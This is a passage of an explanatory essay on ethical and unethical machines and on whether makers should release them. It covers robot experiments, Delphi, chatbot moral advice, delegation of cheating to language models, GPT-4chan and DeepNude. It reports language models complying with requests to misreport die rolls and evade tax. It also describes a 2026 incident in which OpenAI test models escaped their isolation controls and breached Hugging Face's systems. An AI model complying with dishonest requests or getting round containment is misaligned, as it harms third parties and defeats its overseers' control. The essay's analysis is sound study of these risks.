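Here d is the person's final distance in metres from the wrong button, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. If the person ends at the wrong button, d is 0, exp(2.5) is about 12.2, and the score is 1 divided by 13.2, or about 0.08. If the person ends 2 metres away, exp(−17.5) is almost zero and the score is about 1. The score rises steeply in between, from 0.5 at a quarter of a metre to 0.92 at half a metre, so it works almost like a yes-or-no test of whether the person ended at the wrong button.

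The software calculates this score twice for each action, once for the person and once for the robot. A single line of code then determines which score counts.

| Version | Score that counts | If the person heads for the wrong button | If the person heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The person's | The robot waves and points to the right one | The robot leaves her alone |
| Competitive | The robot's own | The robot goes to the right button itself | The robot goes to the right button itself |
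| Aggressive | The person's, with a minus sign | The robot does nothing | The robot points to the wrong one |

Suppose the person is heading for the wrong button. In the helpful version, doing nothing scores 0.08 and pointing to the right button scores about 1. The software enforces the best action whenever it beats the worst by more than 0.2, so the robot points to the right button. In the aggressive version, the minus sign changes these scores to −0.08 and about −1, so the robot does nothing and lets her lose. If she is heading for the right button, the aggressive robot's best action is to point to the wrong one, even though it gains nothing by doing so.

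Even though the program is short, the competitive robot's score does not quite measure what its designers wanted. The formula rewards distance from the wrong button rather than arrival at the right one. If the robot starts 1.5 metres from the wrong button, and the right button is 2 metres from the wrong one, standing still scores only a few millionths less than walking to the right button and winning. The robot still walks, because the software picks the highest score, however small the lead.

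### What two robots can prove

Vanderelst and Winfield show only three runs of each situation, but those are enough to prove that changing a single line of code can make at least one moral machine immoral.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about harm to people. The red robot's program made it follow the advice of Walter, the blue robot, so the aggressive version of Walter could hardly fail. A person who had lost twice by following Walter's advice might stop taking it.

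Vanderelst and Winfield also claim more broadly that anyone can exploit the abilities of an ethical robot to make an unethical one. They reason that helping people and hurting them effectively both require knowing what people want and how they will react. The aggressive robot is good evidence for this, since it works only by predicting where the person is going and how she will respond to advice. The competitive robot is weaker evidence because it mainly needs to know where the ball is, and a robot with X-ray vision and no ethical software could also beat the person to the ball.

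The broader claim is also less worrying for machines that can do very little. Somebody could reverse the rule in the ladybird-sparing vacuum cleaner so that it hunted ladybirds, but no person would be any worse off. GOODBOT is nearly as simple and would be more dangerous, because its list of warning phrases could help someone pick out desperate people in order to prey on them. (BESTBOT's face recognition raises the same problem.)

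A learned model has no single line of code that determines whose interests count, but fine-tuning can have a similar effect to changing one, and in the case of emergent misalignment it did so by accident. Some designers make moral behaviour adjustable on purpose. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, argue that no single robot can suit every ethical setting, because requirements differ from region to region and can change quickly. They propose a method for tuning a robot's character to its surroundings and demonstrate it in a simulated home for an elderly resident. Real care homes may well need such tuning, but unless the makers limit the settings, a manager could presumably also use them to make a robot less considerate.

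For these reasons, how a machine is released matters more than whether it is labelled moral or immoral. A player who can only use the finished robot is clearly better off with the helpful version than with the aggressive one. Someone with the source code can turn any of the three versions into either of the other two, so it makes almost no difference to that person which one the makers publish. A panel that would refuse to release the aggressive robot's code should therefore have much the same doubts about the helpful robot's code.

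Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical remedy in which a robot would confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker, who could presumably delete the check too. They concluded that engineers can't prevent the misuse of robots, and that governments must do so through regulation and legislation. Without such laws, they expected the development of ethical robots to increase the risk of malpractice. In 2016, they found that product liability law and weapons law already covered some robots, but that the proposed codes of conduct for robotics were not binding.

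A law would probably work better against a company that sells cheating robots than against someone who changes one line of code at home. Vanderelst and Winfield still support building ethical robots, and they offer their paper's data and code under a Creative Commons licence. Sharing them seems reasonable, because the robot is a toy and has only cheated another toy robot.

### Delphi on a public website

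Delphi went wrong without anyone altering it. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. They combined these judgements from existing collections and called them the Commonsense Norm Bank. The judgements came mainly from educated white crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) in the United States.

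The team preferred examples to written principles because principles conflict. Someone deciding whether to lie to protect a loved one's feelings has to break either the rule against lying or the rule against hurting people. Examples also helped the researchers keep their own moral views out of the machine, though they admit they could not do so completely.

Delphi handled context well. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong. On new examples from the Norm Bank, its answers matched the crowdworkers' 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. Practice with such examples explains part of the gap, since GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent when the researchers put some in its prompt. These scores measure agreement with a particular group of Americans, not how moral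 a machine is, so a machine that scored 100 per cent would share that group's prejudices.

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi on a public website in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors could fairly easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. It also seemed to favour the rich. Its verdict on spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was "okay", and became negative only at $15 billion. Within days the site carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything. Jiang and colleagues report more than four million queries in their revised preprint.

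The researchers later measured the bias by inserting 213 descriptions of people into 38 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counting every disagreement as a failure. Delphi failed in about 105 of the 8,094 cases, or 1.3 per cent. The rate was highest, at 6 per cent, for descriptions of wealth and class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the failures may therefore reflect how the world treats poor people, rather than views in Delphi's training data about how it should treat them.

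The public demonstration did help the researchers improve the machine. They selected 78,131 of the visitors' queries, had crowdworkers correct the answers, and trained a new version, Delphi+, which failed in 0.7 per cent of the cases, down from 1.3 per cent. This is a fair argument for open release, but the team could probably have collected many of the same queries by inviting a few hundred people to try to break Delphi before the website opened to everyone.

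Some critics objected to any attempt to automate ethical decisions by predicting moral judgements from text, not just to Delphi's bad answers. They thought machine ethics should focus on technology that people use now or will use soon, and should prioritise transparency, democratic values and clear accountability. On this view, a more accurate Delphi would not solve the problem, because nobody is accountable for a verdict assembled from thousands of anonymous opinions.

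Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi describes what people think, not what is right, and that it "certainly is not ready" to guide anyone's daily decisions. This defence would be stronger if the website had phrased its answers as predictions. "It's wrong" looked like a verdict to visitors, but it was based on evidence that a group of crowdworkers would probably have disapproved.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work on Delphi in 2025, more than three years after the website opened. The article describes the code, the models and the Norm Bank as publicly available. The project's own page, *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, last updated in February 2025), is more restrictive. Anyone can download the code, but people who want the data have to fill in a form, and those who want the trained models have to write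 to the lead author. It makes sense to restrict the models most for a machine like Delphi, because the institute could switch its website to Delphi+ but could not replace copies of the old weights.

### Who follows a chatbot's moral advice?

Walter could mislead the red robot because the red robot always obeyed. But people can ignore a machine, so how dangerous it is depends partly on how often they follow it.

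*Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reviewed how machines can influence people's behaviour as role models, advisers, partners in wrongdoing, and delegates that act for them. The evidence was mixed, but on balance it leaned against the idea that adults copy machines. One large experiment had found that AI advice corrupted people about as much as human advice did. Köbis and colleagues worried most about partners and delegates, because these let people profit from wrongdoing and still feel good about themselves.

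ChatGPT came out the following year and gave moral advice to anyone who asked. In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They started a new conversation each time and changed only the wording. Some answers were for the sacrifice and others were against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

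Participants in their experiment read one of these answers and then judged a version of the trolley problem. In the switch version, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others read that it came from a moral adviser. The experiment had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two recommendations, two supposed sources and three wordings of each answer.

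The advice changed people's judgements in both dilemmas and reversed the majority view in the bridge dilemma. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot made almost no difference. Yet 80 per cent of participants said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice. Only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have done so, and 79 per cent thought they were more ethical than the others.

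These results come from only 767 of the 1,851 Americans recruited, those who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers had announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense for studying advice that people have taken in, but the results may not apply to people who skim. Because everyone received advice, the experiment could not show which recommendation had influenced people, or by how much.

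Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a group that received no advice. Of the 111 Japanese adults in this group, 50.5 per cent approved of diverting the trolley (the switch dilemma) and 22.5 per cent approved of pushing the stranger (the bridge dilemma). Another 1,814 people each faced one of four decisions, two of them about the trolley, with advice from either ChatGPT or a supposed expert. Advice from both sources shifted answers to the switch dilemma but had no detectable effect on the bridge dilemma, where Krügel and colleagues had found that advice reversed the majority view.

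Ikeda suggests that advice has less influence on decisions that arouse strong negative emotions, such as whether to push someone off a bridge. It may also matter that Krügel's team kept only people who remembered the advice. Ikeda's comparison group is not ideal either, since its members completed several tasks in a separate survey a few weeks earlier. Ikeda and Krügel's team both found that a chatbot can sway people on the less emotional dilemma, and that people treat its advice much as they treat a human's.

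Influence isn't always harmful, since good advice should influence people. Krügel and colleagues say that ChatGPT corrupted its users' judgement because its advice was arbitrary: a slightly different question could have produced the opposite recommendation. Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond the first version. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' moral judgements could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A panel that tested such a model before release could therefore pass or fail it because of how the questions were written.

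A consistent adviser would bring a different problem, because if millions of people consulted it, a company could shift many of their judgements in the same direction with an update, perhaps without meaning to. Friends also give questionable moral advice, but they don't all change their minds at once. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian (more willing to sacrifice one person for several) from one version to the next.

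The influence of a machine's moral advice may not last. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, found that robot advisers swayed moral choices as effectively as human ones, but that people often moved back towards their first preference when they heard a different recommendation. That fits Krügel and colleagues' suggestion to teach users to ask a chatbot for opposing arguments. They also consider having chatbots decline moral questions, but doubt that a chatbot would recognise every everyday dilemma. They don't think telling people that they are talking to a machine is enough, since their own participants followed the advice anyway.

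### Machines that cheat on request

A machine can also do harm by carrying out an instruction that a person would refuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues examined this in thirteen experiments across four studies (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025).

The first study used a standard test of honesty. Each of 597 participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them. The second study repeated this with 801 people, who could choose whether to use the program, and got very similar results.

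| How the participant produced the reports | Honest participants, both studies |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers had expected people to cheat more when they could get the program to lie without explicitly telling it to. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, unlike someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6". The figure for the dial probably overstates dishonesty slightly, because anyone who moved it even one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating. The researchers had not expected so many people to write dishonest rules, and the option of giving a vague instruction can't explain that.

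None of these programs was designed to be immoral. They followed simple instructions, and one of them would have been honest if its user had left the dial set to accuracy. Anyone who wants to release a similar program safely should therefore consider its controls as well as its behaviour, and avoid controls that let people stay vague about what they are asking for.

The third study used language models, which people instruct in ordinary words. Participants said that about a quarter of the instructions they wrote asked for some cheating, and they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people, whom they paid to comply, and to four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The people and the models responded differently. When the instructions asked for full cheating, Llama complied 79 per cent of the time and the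 other three models 98 per cent.

The fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Here the machines complied with about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong. Across both studies, the human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money.

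Most people would not call these models immoral machines, since their makers train them to refuse many harmful requests. Köbis and colleagues tested whether a reminder would help. One summarised the companies' stated values and described dishonesty and harm as violations of fairness and integrity. Another described misreporting a die roll as dishonest. A third flatly prohibited misreporting. The researchers placed each reminder either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's message.

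In the die-roll test, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the six combinations. The three newer models mostly kept cheating with five of them, and stopped only when the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's message. An appeal to general values did much less than a narrow rule about dice, though it is closer to what machine ethicists hope a moral machine will respond to. Narrow rules are hard to use in a general-purpose model because its maker would have to think of every way to cheat in advance. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and their successors may refuse more often, but the oldest model was the easiest to restrain, so a maker shouldn't assume improvement without rerunning the test.

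Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better when they delegated in a game where group members must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. This finding and the die-roll finding can both be right, because the game tests how far people cooperate and the die-roll task tests whether they lie for money.

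In an additional experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. An honest machine may therefore do little good where people can just as easily get a dishonest one. That gives makers a reason to withhold a dishonest machine even if they release an honest one, provided that nobody else supplies a dishonest one.

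## Does withholding a machine prevent harm?

Makers who withhold a dishonest machine can rarely be sure that nobody else will release one. According to the replaceability argument, this is a reason to publish, because withholding a machine is pointless if someone else will build the same thing. For example, a student who has trained a chatbot to lie might reason that ten other students could do it by the summer, so she would lose a publication and protect nobody by keeping hers private.

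Hagendorff thinks people use this argument to wave away all sorts of ethical concerns, and he has two replies. One is that moral behaviour is contagious. Researchers who hold back set an example that others copy, while those who say that someone else will do it anyway encourage a general lack of accountability. The evidence he cites is rather remote from the laboratory, since it includes a study of how solar panels spread and another of how sustainable diets might. People can see the panels on a neighbour's roof, but they can't see a machine that its maker has quietly kept. Restraint can therefore spread only if researchers announce it, and an announcement also tells everyone that the machine is possible. (OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2, and students replicated it anyway.)

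His other reply is that major innovations are not inevitable. The student can say only that others might build the chatbot, and she would have to estimate how likely that is. Hagendorff concedes that another institute may make the same discovery at the same time and publish it, and that dangerous methods often become easier to get eventually.

Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that careful release could substantially reduce harm even if it only slowed the spread of a technology, because society could use the time to strengthen its defences. To show that withholding was pointless, the student would therefore need to know that someone else would publish an equally harmful chatbot almost at once.

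### Harm beyond what people could already do

She would have a better case if people could already do the same harm without her chatbot. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use the term *marginal risk* for the extra risk that open models bring compared with a baseline such as existing technology or closed models. For example, if an open language model gives accurate information about germs that cause pandemics, but the same information is already on the internet, the model adds little risk.

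They propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse, and try them on two cases.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Faked intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states find flaws to exploit | People make sexual images of acquaintances or public figures |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already produced such images |
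| Describe the existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Online platforms can take images down |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful misuse | Open models can depict specific people, need little skill, and have already done harm |
| Ask how easily defences could improve | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Authorities can act against specially tuned models and the images, but not recall general image generators |
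| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools | People will go on misusing the models already released |

They rated the marginal risk as low in the first case and considerable in the second. The makers permanently lose control of the weights in both cases, so that loss alone does not determine how dangerous a release is.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong. Practice has apparently not improved much, since *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what is already available. It adds that a comparison made on the day of release can go out of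 date, because people may later fine-tune away a model's protections. Some models can also tell a test from real use, which makes it harder to measure what they would do.

How much risk publishing a model's weights adds depends a lot on the alternative. Kapoor and colleagues warn makers who compare it with offering a hosted service not to assume that the service is safe, because its safeguards can fail. Schreiber and Goldstein, for instance, made their misaligned GPT-4o through a hosted service. Compared with that service, publishing a similar open model would add less risk than it first appears.

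Not everyone accepts that makers should compare their work with what others have done or will do. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) say researchers should not excuse publication on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same thing or that the work adds only a little to what is already in print. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose ten groups each publish a voice-cloning program slightly better than the last. Each group can truthfully say it added little, but together they have given fraudsters a useful tool.

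This is a good objection to judging papers one at a time, but it is strongest when other researchers are likely to follow the same rule. If one group withholds its program while the other nine publish, it gives up the benefits of publication and prevents almost nothing. It seems reasonable to judge a single release by its marginal risk when replacements are plainly available, and to consider the whole field when a conference or a group of laboratories is setting a policy that many people will follow.

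### When publication helps defenders

Publication can also prevent harm by helping people defend themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe compare what attackers and defenders gain from a publication, starting with what each side would have known anyway. An attacker gains little if he would have discovered the method himself or learned it from other attackers, or if he can't understand or use it. The attackers who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the work but not to have invented it.

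Who benefits most from a release depends on what the maker publishes. Code is most useful to less skilled attackers, since a highly skilled one could recreate it from the paper. Trained weights are most useful to people who could not afford the training.

Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something new from it, if an effective defence exists, and if they can afford to spread that defence widely. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software often meets all three conditions. The program's maker can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy would protect users less.

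Publishing other kinds of knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. In 2003, a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices, hotels and apartment buildings use, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The locks couldn't be fixed over the internet, as software can, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, because a design for a centrifuge that enriches uranium doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

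Shevlane and Dafoe think the weaknesses AI exploits are often harder to fix than software flaws, and more like flaws in physical locks, because they are ordinary social habits. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, which is useful, and no patch can make them stop. A chatbot that lies about medicines would exploit a similar habit, since patients have to trust somebody's advice.

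Publication might still help defenders build a detector, but attackers who can download the detector could use it to discard the fakes it catches. When Grover's developers tried this with articles from their model, which writes fake news, the remaining articles were harder to detect. A detector for fake voices would also have to listen to private calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Large companies such as Facebook often need to prepare the defence, and they employ enough researchers to discover many threats themselves.

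Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it. They considered only security, and say that the general benefits of sharing a technology might still outweigh the harm. They were writing about deliberate attacks, but suggest in an appendix that the same reasoning could apply to unintended harm, with one difference that matters for emergent misalignment: the fault is in the machine, so other researchers may be able to repair it once they know about it.

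### What a delay is worth

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together:

harm averted = monthly harm × months until an equivalent appears × share of misusers without a substitute

Suppose a released machine would do 100 units of harm a month. If someone else publishes an equivalent after 4 months, and half the misusers have no substitute in the meantime, withholding averts 100 × 4 × ½ = 200 units. The other half would have done their harm with some other tool, so withholding makes no difference to them. (This assumes that all the misusers are equally harmful.)

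The maker then has to compare the 200 units of harm prevented with the benefits lost, which neither Kapoor and colleagues nor Shevlane and Dafoe tried to include in their frameworks. If researchers and other honest users would have gained 60 units a month from the machine, they would lose 240 units over 4 months without it, and the maker should publish it. If most of them could get what they needed from a paper, they might lose only 40 units, and the maker should withhold the machine.

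Hagendorff's point about probability can change the answer a great deal. Suppose an equivalent has only an even chance of appearing after 4 months and otherwise takes 24. The average wait is then 14 months, and withholding averts 700 units rather than 200. A longer wait also means more lost benefits, but the maker may be able to reduce this loss by sharing the machine with selected researchers. The wait becomes longer if others imitate the maker's restraint, and shorter if the announcement gives them the idea of building the machine.

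The number of months is hard to estimate, but there is some evidence for the most capable models. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI compared the best models with public weights to the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests of ability. It found that open models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since the last measurement in October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

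The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of its findings, puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, because open models do worse on private tests. The post acknowledges that its data are imperfect and that some services may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap. In the example above, a lag of seven months would raise the harm averted from 200 units to 350.

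These figures, including Epoch AI's average, may all be wrong for a small research machine. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at the cloud prices of February 2024, and companies have commercial reasons to keep up with their rivals. By contrast, somebody might need only a weekend to make a chatbot that lies about medicines. In that case, withholding one would achieve very little. But it might also be years before anybody bothered, since no company is racing to sell one.

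### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan is a useful case because within about a week its maker used it in public and released it, and others then restricted it. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open language model, on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) puts the training data at 3.3 million threads. The threads dated from 2016 to 2019, and someone else had already published the dataset.

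The fullest account is Andrey Kurenkov's 2022 article in the online magazine The Gradient. Kilcher connected GPT-4chan to bots that posed as people on the same board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts over a few days, half of them within 24 hours. Many users were confused at first but soon suspected a bot because there were so many posts. On 3 June 2022, Kilcher published a video about the experiment and called GPT-4chan "the most horrible model on the internet" in it.

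He also released the trained model on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models, along with code for running it on a server. Anyone could try it on another website. He withheld the code for the bots but offered records of their conversations to researchers who contacted him. The documentation warned that the model was very likely to produce racist, sexist and other offensive text, and strongly advised against using it without strict limits, though he had apparently not set such limits for his own bots.

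Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, objected that no ethics board would have approved the experiment. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer accepted the training and testing but asked why Kilcher had let the model make 30,000 unfiltered posts. Oakden-Rayner replied that many of the message board's readers were teenagers, who had not agreed to take part. She wanted Hugging Face to release the model only to registered researchers who described their project, as medical archives do with patient data.

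Hundreds of researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning Kilcher's decision to deploy the bots. But they accepted that there could be a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech, for example to detect such speech online.

Kilcher responded by asking for one concrete harm that was possible with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words. This was in effect a marginal-risk argument, and the question about the baseline was fair, since both GPT-J and the dataset were freely available. But he asked it within days of the release, when people had had little time to document how those who downloaded the model were using it. Kurenkov compares this to publishing a kit for making malicious software and then pointing out, a few days later, that nobody has yet shown any damage.

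Kurenkov also explains why an alternative that works for an expert may not work for everyone. A person who could program but knew little about AI would have had trouble training GPT-4chan but could have run the finished model much more easily, which is another example of the Goldilocks zone. Kilcher replied that the hard part was making the bots post, and that most websites would block them, as 4chan eventually blocked his. Blocking probably reduced the danger on sites with good defences, but smaller sites might not have had them.

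The model had some value for research. It could have produced examples for training software that detects hate speech, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought it might draw attention to the limits of such models. Kilcher pointed out that it scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov was less impressed because both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions. Other researchers had already trained models to generate hate speech and published their methods without releasing the models.

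Hugging Face at first left the model available but disabled the feature that let visitors try it on the page. It then quickly released a system for restricting access, and soon afterwards disabled downloads altogether. Fortune (2022) reports that people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times before Delangue acted, and Kurenkov puts the total at more than 1,400 by the time it was removed.

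By then the restriction could not achieve much. One user had put the model on the Internet Archive, a free online library, and posted the link in the same Hugging Face discussion. In *Conditions for availability*, another discussion on the site, Kilcher asked when access would return because many researchers wanted him to run tests. Someone replied with links to two versions. Researchers who respected the restriction still had to wait, even though anyone willing to ignore it could download a copy. The original dataset also stayed public.

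By March 2025, a user had uploaded a similar model to Hugging Face itself, under a name that recalls that of Kilcher's model (v2ray, in *GPT4chan-8B*). This shows that others could and would build such a machine, though they might not have done so without him, since the name suggests that his project gave them the idea.

Withholding the weights would probably have delayed misuse by people who could run a model but not train one, though nobody knows how many of the 1,400 downloads were theirs. It would not have prevented the 30,000 posts, the best-documented harm in the case, because Kilcher made them with his own copy before he released anything.

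### DeepNude after its withdrawal

Kilcher could say that many lists of swear words were already available. The developers of DeepNude had no comparable excuse, because their program made it easy to turn photographs of women into fake nudes, a malicious task that had required skill. Hagendorff reports that the program sold quickly, and it stayed in use after its developers withdrew it.

People had long faked nudes with Photoshop before such programs existed. Automation made the work faster and opened it to people who had never learned to edit a picture. Kapoor and colleagues mention a bot on the messaging service Telegram that used simple machine-learning techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. A person who wanted one such picture might have found another way to get it, but it is hard to believe that people would have edited 100,000 by hand.

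DeepNude is a stronger case for withholding than GPT-4chan because many of its users presumably had no easy substitute, the harm fell on identifiable women, and the program offered no obvious benefit. Withdrawing it was worth trying for the same reasons. A withdrawal can deter people who would buy a program from its website but would not search for a pirated copy, though nobody seems to have measured how many people were deterred in this case.

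Once copies are circulating, the remaining options mostly address how people use them. Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally no longer feasible to stop the spread of image models, since many can run on a phone or laptop. They still consider it feasible to act against models tuned specifically to make harmful images, and against the images themselves. One charity, for instance, coordinates the removal of known images across several platforms. These measures help less when people share the images anonymously or through encrypted messages.

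### Whether an unreleased machine stays put

The replaceability argument is about other people's machines, but the withheld machine can also cause harm. Someone may leak it, as happened with Stable Diffusion, or the makers may share it with a group too large to control. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1, from March 2023, as evidence that limits on who may use a model's weights are hard to enforce.

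In July 2026, unreleased models reached outside organisations without being leaked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking ability of several of its models internally, with reduced safeguards. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, the company that had cut off GPT-4chan four years earlier. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that this model was never intended for the public.

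Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models got into other third parties' systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. To its credit, the company disclosed this in its own technical report in August, but those signs had given it reason to doubt its controls before the breach.

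Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their account of how the models worked together that week is independent, but outsiders depend largely on what OpenAI chose to report about the warning signs in earlier weeks.

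The incident also affects the estimate of marginal risk for hacking. When Kapoor and colleagues rated that risk as low in 2024, they assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. The models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, so the breach doesn't prove that anyone could do the same with a downloaded model. But if open models are six or seven months behind in cyber capabilities, that may become possible by early 2027.

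These events show that the danger of keeping a machine in the laboratory depends on what it can do and how its makers test it. Researchers may give a withheld model fewer safeguards than a public one, because they want to see what it can do and don't expect outsiders to use it. But the events don't show that OpenAI should have released the model, since that would have given the same abilities to people who wanted to use them for crime.

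GPT-4chan could only produce text, and it couldn't post on 4chan until Kilcher connected it to his bots. A maker can keep a machine like that harmless by guarding the weights and leaving it unconnected. A model that can search for security flaws and act on them needs much stronger containment, and OpenAI's attempt to contain one failed.

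## What are the makers of a machine responsible for?

Punishing the models that broke into Hugging Face would make little sense. OpenAI built them, reduced their safeguards and ran the tests, so anyone who wants an explanation will ask the company. The makers' responsibility is harder to judge when they give a machine away and a stranger uses it to do harm.

One case for withholding rests on what makers owe to the people a machine might hurt. Set out step by step, this *responsibility argument* runs as follows:

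1. A machine cannot bear moral responsibility for the harm it does, so people have to.
2. Its makers can foresee that somebody will seriously misuse it.
3. By releasing it, they contribute to that misuse.
4. Withholding it would cost little compared with the harm.
5. Therefore, they ought to withhold it.

### Is there always a person to blame?

In 2010, a group of British experts in robotics, law, the arts and social science drafted five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) later published them formally in *Principles of Robotics*. One rule is that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) explains that the academics in the group worried that companies or governments could exploit people's eagerness to identify with machines by setting up a robot as the responsible party.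 A care home whose robot had dropped a patient, for example, might blame the robot's "decision".

Another rule is that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues suggest a register like the one Britain keeps for cars, or an online licence that names the manufacturer and whoever acquired the robot. An injured person would then know whom to approach first, though this needn't be the maker. Users and owners have responsibilities too, and a designer and a user might share the fault if the design and the user's modifications both contributed to a malfunction. So the fact that a machine isn't to blame doesn't show that its makers are. A register would work better for robots than for a model's weights, since someone who copies a model and retrains it to harass people is unlikely to register.

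Some machine ethicists hold makers more responsible. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons want to blame a machine's designers and builders for its bad behaviour, and Alejandro Rosas thinks the designer is obviously responsible when a machine behaves badly because of a factual error.

This is fair only if designers have enough control over what their machines do. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that designers of machines that learn often don't. He says that with ordinary products, responsibility depends on the instructions. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that changes how it walks. It learns that galloping saves its battery, and injures a small child while running around the flat. The manufacturer didn't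 program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias uses the term *responsibility gap* for cases like this, where nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed.

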